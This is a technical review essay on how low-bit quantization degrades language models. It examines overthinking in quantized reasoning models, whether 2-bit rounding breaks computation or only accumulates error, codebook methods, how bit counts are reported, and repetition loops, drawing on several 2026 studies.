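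Across 28 combinations of model and quantization, Lotfi and colleagues found that the models that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the most. This is consistent with two explanations. A quantized model might write more because problems have become harder for it, or the extra writing might itself lead to wrong answers.

They therefore examined the 1.5B model's wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They labelled a mistake as overthinking if the model reached the right answer in its working but did not give it as the final answer. GPT-5 did most of the labelling, and people agreed with its labels in more than 95% of the cases they checked.

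They also tried to reduce overthinking directly by subtracting a fixed penalty, at every step, from the scores of 50 tokens that express hesitation, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". A penalty of 1 divides the odds of choosing one of these tokens over a token not on the list by e, or about 2.7. The last column follows from the other two.

| Version of the 1.5B model | Wrong answers | Overthinking | Other mistakes |
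|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 19 | 53 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 103 |
| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 104 |
| W4A4KV4, with penalty | 143 | 34 | 109 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 265 | 139 | 126 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ, with penalty | 194 | 58 | 136 |

Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 additional mistakes with AWQ but only 20 of the 70 with GPTQ, so most of the additional mistakes with GPTQ have another cause. Some mistakes may also be wrongly labelled as overthinking. A model that writes 23,000 tokens about a problem, as this one did on average with AWQ, will go through many candidate answers and may mention the right one without having a good reason to prefer it.

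The penalty on hesitation words is stronger evidence because it changes the model's behaviour. It removed 81 overthinking mistakes from the AWQ version and added only 10 others, so the model could have kept many of the answers it abandoned. The average response length on MATH-500 fell from 23,400 tokens to 12,900. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect on length or accuracy. Making the hesitation words more likely increased length by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34%.

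Lotfi and colleagues also explain why rounding might favour these words. They gave the original model and the 3-bit AWQ version the same text and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. It was highest at words such as "wait" and lowest at mathematical symbols, and it rose strongly with the original model's uncertainty about the next token.

We should expect most of that correlation from any small disturbance. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and rounding shifts the difference between their scores by 0.5. If each had a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence between the original and rounded predictions is about 0.03. If one had a probability of 0.99 and the shift counts against it, the divergence is about 0.0015. The correlation can therefore appear even if rounding doesn't affect hesitation words in particular, because these words tend to be among the likely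 tokens where the model is undecided, and any error changes the prediction more there.

Small changes at such points can add up. If a model has a 50% chance of stopping after each round of checking, it goes through two rounds on average. If rounding lowers that chance to 40%, the average rises by 25%, to two and a half rounds. This explains longer reasoning only if the errors make stopping less likely overall, which the correlation with uncertainty does not establish.

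The penalty's benefit is less specific to rounding than the 1.5B model's results suggest. The penalty raised the unrounded 14B model's average score by 3.4 points, but changed the scores of its heavily rounded versions by between −0.2 and +2.0. The 7B Qwen model and QwQ-32B also gained more without rounding than with it. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Lotfi and colleagues report each version's score at its best penalty strength. Overthinking is evidently a general weakness of these models, and rounding makes it much worse in the smallest one.

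Accuracy can also fall with little increase in output length. With 3-bit AWQ weights, the 8B Llama model lost 14.5 points while its outputs grew only 5% longer.

Other ways of shortening the reasoning often lowered accuracy, so some of the extra text must be useful. When Lian and colleagues told a 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to restate earlier steps, it wrote 30% less on a programming test, but its score fell from 90% to 81%. At 3 bits, three different prompts for brevity each lowered the score by 5 to 11 points. Penalizing every token that had already appeared also shortened the reasoning and often lowered accuracy.

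Liu and colleagues reached a similar result by forcing models to stop reasoning early or to continue. Quantized models usually did better when they reasoned for longer, but they gained less than the unquantized models and performed worse when the reasoning became very long.

The choice of sample text for GPTQ had a larger effect than any of these prompts. When Lian and colleagues used encyclopedia articles to round Qwen3-4B to 3 bits, the model averaged 28% on their tests and wrote 30,000 tokens per problem. With mathematical reasoning written by the original model, it averaged 65% and wrote 12,000. A version they trained to work with 3-bit weights averaged 68% with 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 for the original. Three bits per weight were evidently enough for most of what these tests measure, and much of the damage came from GPTQ's choice of rounded weights.

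## Does two-bit rounding cause a different kind of failure?

At 4 bits a model may lose some rare facts, while at 2 bits the same model often produces gibberish. Rounding error grows steeply as the number of bits falls, so the gibberish could be the same damage on a larger scale. Or part of the calculation could stop working, even with a perfect input to that part.

If two-bit rounding only causes more of the same damage, a method that reduces the error should gradually restore the model's performance. But if it breaks part of the calculation, small improvements should not help until that part works again.

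Models rounded to 2 bits with GPTQ look broken internally, but a steady rise in error could also produce most of the signs of this. Better rounding keeps some of the same models working with almost no extra bits.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that models fail in two ways. In signal degradation, the model still calculates normally, but accumulated errors make the result less precise. In computation collapse, key components stop working, and the information is lost in the early layers.

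Researchers rounded Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, using one scale for every 128 weights, and asked it to complete sentences such as "The capital of [country] is". At 16 bits it completed 7,777 of them correctly. At 4 bits it got 2,116 of those wrong, or 27%, although 4-bit rounding lowered its MMLU score by only about two points. At 2 bits its accuracy fell to zero.

When the 4-bit model was wrong, it usually still ranked the right answer near the top, often in the first five. The 2-bit model ranked the right answer thousands of places down and produced very common words such as "the".

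The logit lens applies the output head to the residual stream at each layer, as if the model ended there, to show how a prediction forms. In the 4-bit model, the right answer emerged in the middle and late layers, but more weakly than in the original. In the 2-bit model, the right answer's probability stayed near zero in every layer.

Zhou and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the later layers still worked. They ran the original and rounded models on the same sentence, copied the original's residual stream at one layer and one token into the rounded model, and let the rounded model finish. At 4 bits, replacing just the vector for the last token of the subject (such as the country's name) in an early layer often raised the probability of the right answer substantially, so the later layers could still use a clean input. At 2 bits, the same replacement had almost no effect.

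They also set single vectors to zero to find out which ones the prediction depends on. The 4-bit model depended on the same tokens and layers as the original, while the 2-bit model showed no clear pattern. The 2-bit result means little, because the test measures how far the right answer's probability drops, and at 2 bits that probability is already near zero.

### Inside the blocks

For each neuron in a feed-forward block, Llama computes two numbers. It passes one of them, the gate, through a function that mostly suppresses negative values, then multiplies the result by the other number. A gate of 2 becomes 1.76, but a gate of −2 becomes −0.24. An error that changes the gate's sign can therefore switch a neuron on or off.

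Zhou and colleagues compared these neurons and the resulting vectors with the original model's, using the facts that the 4-bit model had lost.

| Measure, at the last token of the subject | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gates with the wrong sign | Few | Over 30% |
| Overlap of the most active neurons | High | About 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of the feed-forward output | About 0.8 | Near 0 |
| Similarity of the 50 main directions of the activations | Over 0.8 | Near 0 |
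| Alignment of the error with the original's 50 main directions | About 0.3 | About 0.8 |

The overlap figure is the number of neurons in the top 1% of both models divided by the number in the top 1% of either. A value of 0.1 means that the two groups share about 18% of their members, compared with 1% for groups chosen at random. At 2 bits, attention also spread over more tokens in every layer, and its focus moved away from the tokens that the original model attended to.

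Zhou and colleagues conclude from the error alignment that 2-bit error directly interferes with the model's main features, while 4-bit error resembles random noise.

### Repairs that help only at 4 bits

For 4-bit models, Zhou and colleagues tried two repairs that need no training. The first stores the most sensitive weights more precisely. In Llama and Mistral, where most of the damage came from the early layers, they kept the first two layers at 8 bits. In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, where the damage came from all layers, they stored the weights with the most extreme outliers more precisely. The second repair finds the layer whose logit-lens prediction is most confident and multiplies that layer's token scores by a constant between 2 and 9, depending on the model.

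| Model | Facts lost at 4 bits | Recovered by protecting weights | Recovered by both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,116 of 7,777 | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 507 of 4,294 | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 497 of 4,055 | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 774 of 6,375 | 34% | 64% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the repairs work. They cover only questions that one particular rounding got wrong, and a different rounding would get some of those right by chance. When Zhou and colleagues rounded Llama to 4 bits with AWQ and made no repair, it answered 28% of the same questions correctly. The figures also don't count any correct answers that the repairs made wrong. But 68% is well above 28%, so protecting the early layers probably preserves something that GPTQ damages.

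Zhou and colleagues could not restore a 2-bit model by protecting its sensitive weights or by using EoRA, which adds a small low-rank matrix to each layer to offset the rounding error. They also tried keeping the early layers at 4 or 8 bits and rounding only the later ones to 2 bits. The activations' cosine similarity to those of the original model stayed above 0.9 until the first 2-bit layers, where it collapsed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that 2-bit components cannot process even a good input and that only retraining can restore the model.

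### What a steady rise in error would look like

Another of their experiments is evidence against the claim that 2-bit layers do not function. They rounded Llama's layers to 2 bits one after another, starting from the first, and left the rest at 16 bits. The table covers the facts that the fully 4-bit model had kept.

| Layers at 2 bits | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First layer | 65% |
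| First two | 42% |
| First three | 25% |
| First four | 11% |
| First six | 3% |

The model still answers two-thirds of the questions after its first layer is rounded, which would be unlikely if that layer had stopped working. Rounding each further layer removes roughly a third to a half of the answers that remain. This looks more like damage building up than the instantaneous and irreversible damage that Zhou and colleagues describe.

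A model's accuracy can fall sharply without a sharp change in any one layer, because small losses compound across layers. If each of 32 layers independently preserves 99% of the answers, 72% survive the whole model. At 90% per layer, only 3% survive, and at 60%, practically none do. Real layers are not independent in this way, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

The same is true of single matrices. When Zhou and colleagues rounded only the query and key matrices to 2 bits, Llama correctly answered 49% of the questions that full 4-bit rounding had made it get wrong. When they rounded only the feed-forward matrices to 2 bits, it answered none correctly. The feed-forward blocks are evidently much more fragile, though these questions tested the facts most easily lost.

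Sign flips do not need a threshold either. If a gate and its error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the share of gates that change sign is

arccos(1/√(1 + r)) / π

where r is the error power divided by the gate's own power. An r of 0.01 flips 3% of the signs, 0.28 flips 15%, 1 flips 25% and 1.9 flips 30%. The share rises smoothly, so a rate above 30% shows that the error is large, but not that it is a new kind of error.

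With AWQ at 2 bits, however, nearly 80% of the gates in the middle layers had the wrong sign. Random errors centred on zero would flip at most half, so these errors must push many gates consistently the wrong way. This is the best evidence that 2-bit rounding can do more than increase the noise.

The alignment figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhou and colleagues define the error as the rounded model's activations minus the original's, so any lost signal counts as error. If the original vector is (10, 0) and the rounded model produces (0, 3), the error is (−10, 3), and 92% of its energy lies along the original vector. An alignment of 0.8 is roughly what we should expect once the activations no longer resemble the original. The 4-bit error doesn't look random either. Its alignment with the original's main directions is 0.3, whereas 50 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional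 space would have an alignment of only about 0.01.

A more decisive experiment would add random noise to the original weights in small steps, up to the size of the 2-bit error, and take the same measurements at each step. A sudden jump in the measurements would suggest a breakdown, while a smooth change would suggest accumulated error. If noise as large as the 2-bit error did much less harm than rounding, the pattern of the rounding error would be causing the extra harm. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found such a difference when they rounded activations to 2 bits, but errors in weights may behave differently.

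### Results at 3 bits

Three-bit models help to separate the two views, because if there is a breakdown between 4 and 2 bits, they should clearly resemble either the 4-bit or the 2-bit models. Their internal measurements do resemble those of the 4-bit models, but their scores depend on the task. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row covers the facts that 4-bit GPTQ had lost.

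| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions), GPTQ | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), GPTQ | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Lost facts, AWQ | 100% | 28.2% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

At 3 bits, the main directions of the activations moved away from the original model's in the early layers but partly recovered in the deeper ones, whereas at 2 bits they never recovered.

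Yet the 3-bit model had already lost 82% of its GSM8K score, while keeping nearly two-thirds of its MMLU advantage over guessing. A model can therefore fail almost completely at one task while most of its internal structure survives. In Sukthanker and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-mini's average on written mathematics and programming tasks also fell early, from 65.9 at 4 bits to 3.5 at 3 bits.

### The same model with better rounding

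Zhou and colleagues note that their two kinds of failure don't strictly depend on the number of bits. Sukthanker and colleagues' results support this, because they include Llama-3.1-8B at almost the same precision. For EfficientQAT, VPTQ and YAQA, the table shows the best result from several choices of sample text, picked separately for each column.

| Method | Bits per compressed weight | Seven question-answering tests | Mathematics and programming |
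|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 73.1 | 42.9 |
| Each weight rounded separately | 2.12 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| EfficientQAT (separate rounding with training) | Up to 2.25 | 62.4 | 22.3 |
| VPTQ (codebook) | 2.27 | 63.3 | 19.7 |
| YAQA (codebook) | 2.26 | 65.1 | 26.6 |

EfficientQAT shows that Llama can still work when each weight is limited to a grid of four values, although ordinary rounding does not produce a working version. Unlike BitNet, which is trained with ternary weights from scratch, EfficientQAT starts from the finished model and trains on only tens of millions of tokens, so most of the quantized model's knowledge must come from the original weights.

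The size of the error accounts for much of the difference between ordinary rounding and codebooks. Sukthanker and colleagues measured the error at exactly 2 bits in 20 of Llama's weight matrices. Rounding in groups of 128 gave a relative squared error of 25% with rotation and 28% without. The best possible grid for single weights gave 11.8%, and a codebook for eight weights at a time gave 8.0%.

An error of 8% is about what the earlier formula gives for simple 3-bit rounding of weights with a crest factor of 3. If the size of the error matters more than the number of bits, a 2-bit codebook should do about as much damage as 3-bit GPTQ. With web text as the sample, Llama's GSM8K scores were indeed similar, at 11.9% with YAQA at about 2.3 bits and 10.2% with GPTQ at 3 bits. This favours the view that the damage grows with the error, but it is only one comparison between different studies, and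 YAQA's codebook is not the one whose error was measured.

The kind of text in the sample also matters, because it determines which errors the method penalizes most. Using mathematical text instead of web text as YAQA's sample raised the GSM8K score from 11.9% to 32.5% at the same precision.

A collapse can also come from a software bug. Sukthanker and colleagues found that one model, OLMoE, scored at chance after they rotated it but before they rounded anything. The program had not correctly moved RMSNorm's learned weights into the matrices that follow. Once this was corrected, the model kept 92% of its question-answering score at 2.1 bits. Researchers should therefore test the rotated model at full precision before they blame rounding.

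### How many bits a "2-bit" model uses

Some reported 2-bit successes use far more than 2 bits per weight. VPTQ replaces every eight weights with a 16-bit index, which comes to 2 bits each, but it also has to store the codebook that the indices refer to. A codebook with 65,536 entries of eight 16-bit numbers takes 8.4 million bits. That adds less than 0.1 bits per weight for a matrix with 100 million weights, but 5.3 bits per weight for one with 1.6 million.

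This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which divide their feed-forward blocks into many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. In one set of runs, Sukthanker and colleagues gave every expert matrix in Qwen3-30B-A3B its own codebook, so the "2-bit" model actually used 7.2 bits per weight. Sharing codebooks between experts reduced this to 2.09. With the same mix of sample text, the question-answering average fell from 69.3 to 67.2 and the HumanEval programming score from 48.8% to 34.8%. Most of the success therefore did not depend on the extra bits, though they had improved the programming score.

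The count also usually leaves out the embeddings and the output head, which these methods keep at 16 bits. Dividing the size of the whole compressed model by its number of parameters therefore gives a higher figure.

| Model, compressed with YAQA | Bits per compressed weight | Bits per parameter, whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.3 | 2.4 |

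Phi-4-mini has a large vocabulary for its size, so its unrounded token tables take up more than half of the file. Averages can also hide differences in precision within the cache, as when SPECTRA divides bits unevenly.

A test's prompt format can also make a 2-bit model look undamaged. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was asked to continue code on HumanEval, it scored 34.1% at 2.3 bits and 33.5% at 16 bits. When it received the same problems as chat instructions, it scored 75.0% at 2.3 bits and 92.7% at 16 bits. The 16-bit model does badly in the first format, which leaves little room to measure a loss.

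### Larger models and harder problems

A larger model can tolerate 2-bit rounding much better, but only on easier problems. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with 2-bit GPTQ-style weights and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer.

| Test | Qwen3-32B, 16 bits → 2 bits | Qwen3-8B, 16 bits → 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
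| ARC-Easy (school science) | 94.8% → 94.4% | 94.3% → 85.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.8% → 93.3% | 96.1% → 52.7% |
| WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) | 88.5% → 77.5% | 81.3% → 52.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 66.2% → 42.9% | 59.1% → 17.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 93.0% → 65.0% | 92.4% → 17.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 70.0% → 16.7% | – |

On GSM8K the 32B model lost 2.5 points and the 8B model lost 43. But on AIME the 32B model fell from 21 correct answers out of 30 to 5, so its tolerance did not extend to harder problems. These are single runs on ready-made compressed models, and the paper does not give their effective bit counts. Those counts matter because Zheng and colleagues' 2-bit Qwen3-8B-Base, with one scale per row of weights, scored no better than chance on MMLU.

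Size alone does not prevent a collapse. When Sukthanker and colleagues rounded each weight separately, Qwen3-30B-A3B did no better than guessing, like the small models. It has nearly as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which may be why its total size did not help. The two groups also used different rounding procedures.

Much of the damage in the reasoning tests was repetition. On MATH-500, 90% of the 2-bit 8B model's answers fell into loops and 93% reached the length limit. For the 32B model, the figures were 18% and 13%. Some loops began before the model had found an answer, and others after it had found one but failed to stop. On tests where looping was common, the longer answers made 2-bit models several times slower than the originals.

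Alimaskina and colleagues raised the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 17.2% to 74.2% with a program that detected loops. When the model entered a loop, the program returned its answer if it had already given one, and otherwise reran the whole problem at 16 bits. Because of those reruns, the gain does not measure what the 2-bit weights can do on their own.

A second method is more informative because the 2-bit model still writes the solution, following a short plan written by the 16-bit model. This raised the 32B model's MATH-500 score from 65.0% to 80.6%, but the 8B model's only from 17.2% to 26.4%. The larger model could still use a sound input well, as Zhou's 4-bit models did, but the smaller one mostly could not. Part of the gain may come from solution steps in the plan itself.

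Discouraging repetition can recover lost accuracy without any help from a 16-bit model. On 262 of the harder MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 72.1% at 16 bits and 40.5% with a codebook at 2.09 bits. Sukthanker and colleagues then penalized tokens that had already appeared, which raised the scores to 77.1% and 63.4%, respectively. This narrowed the gap from 31.6 points to 13.7 without changing the weights, so more than half of the apparent loss came from how the program chose each token, and the 2-bit model could still solve many of the problems it had got wrong.
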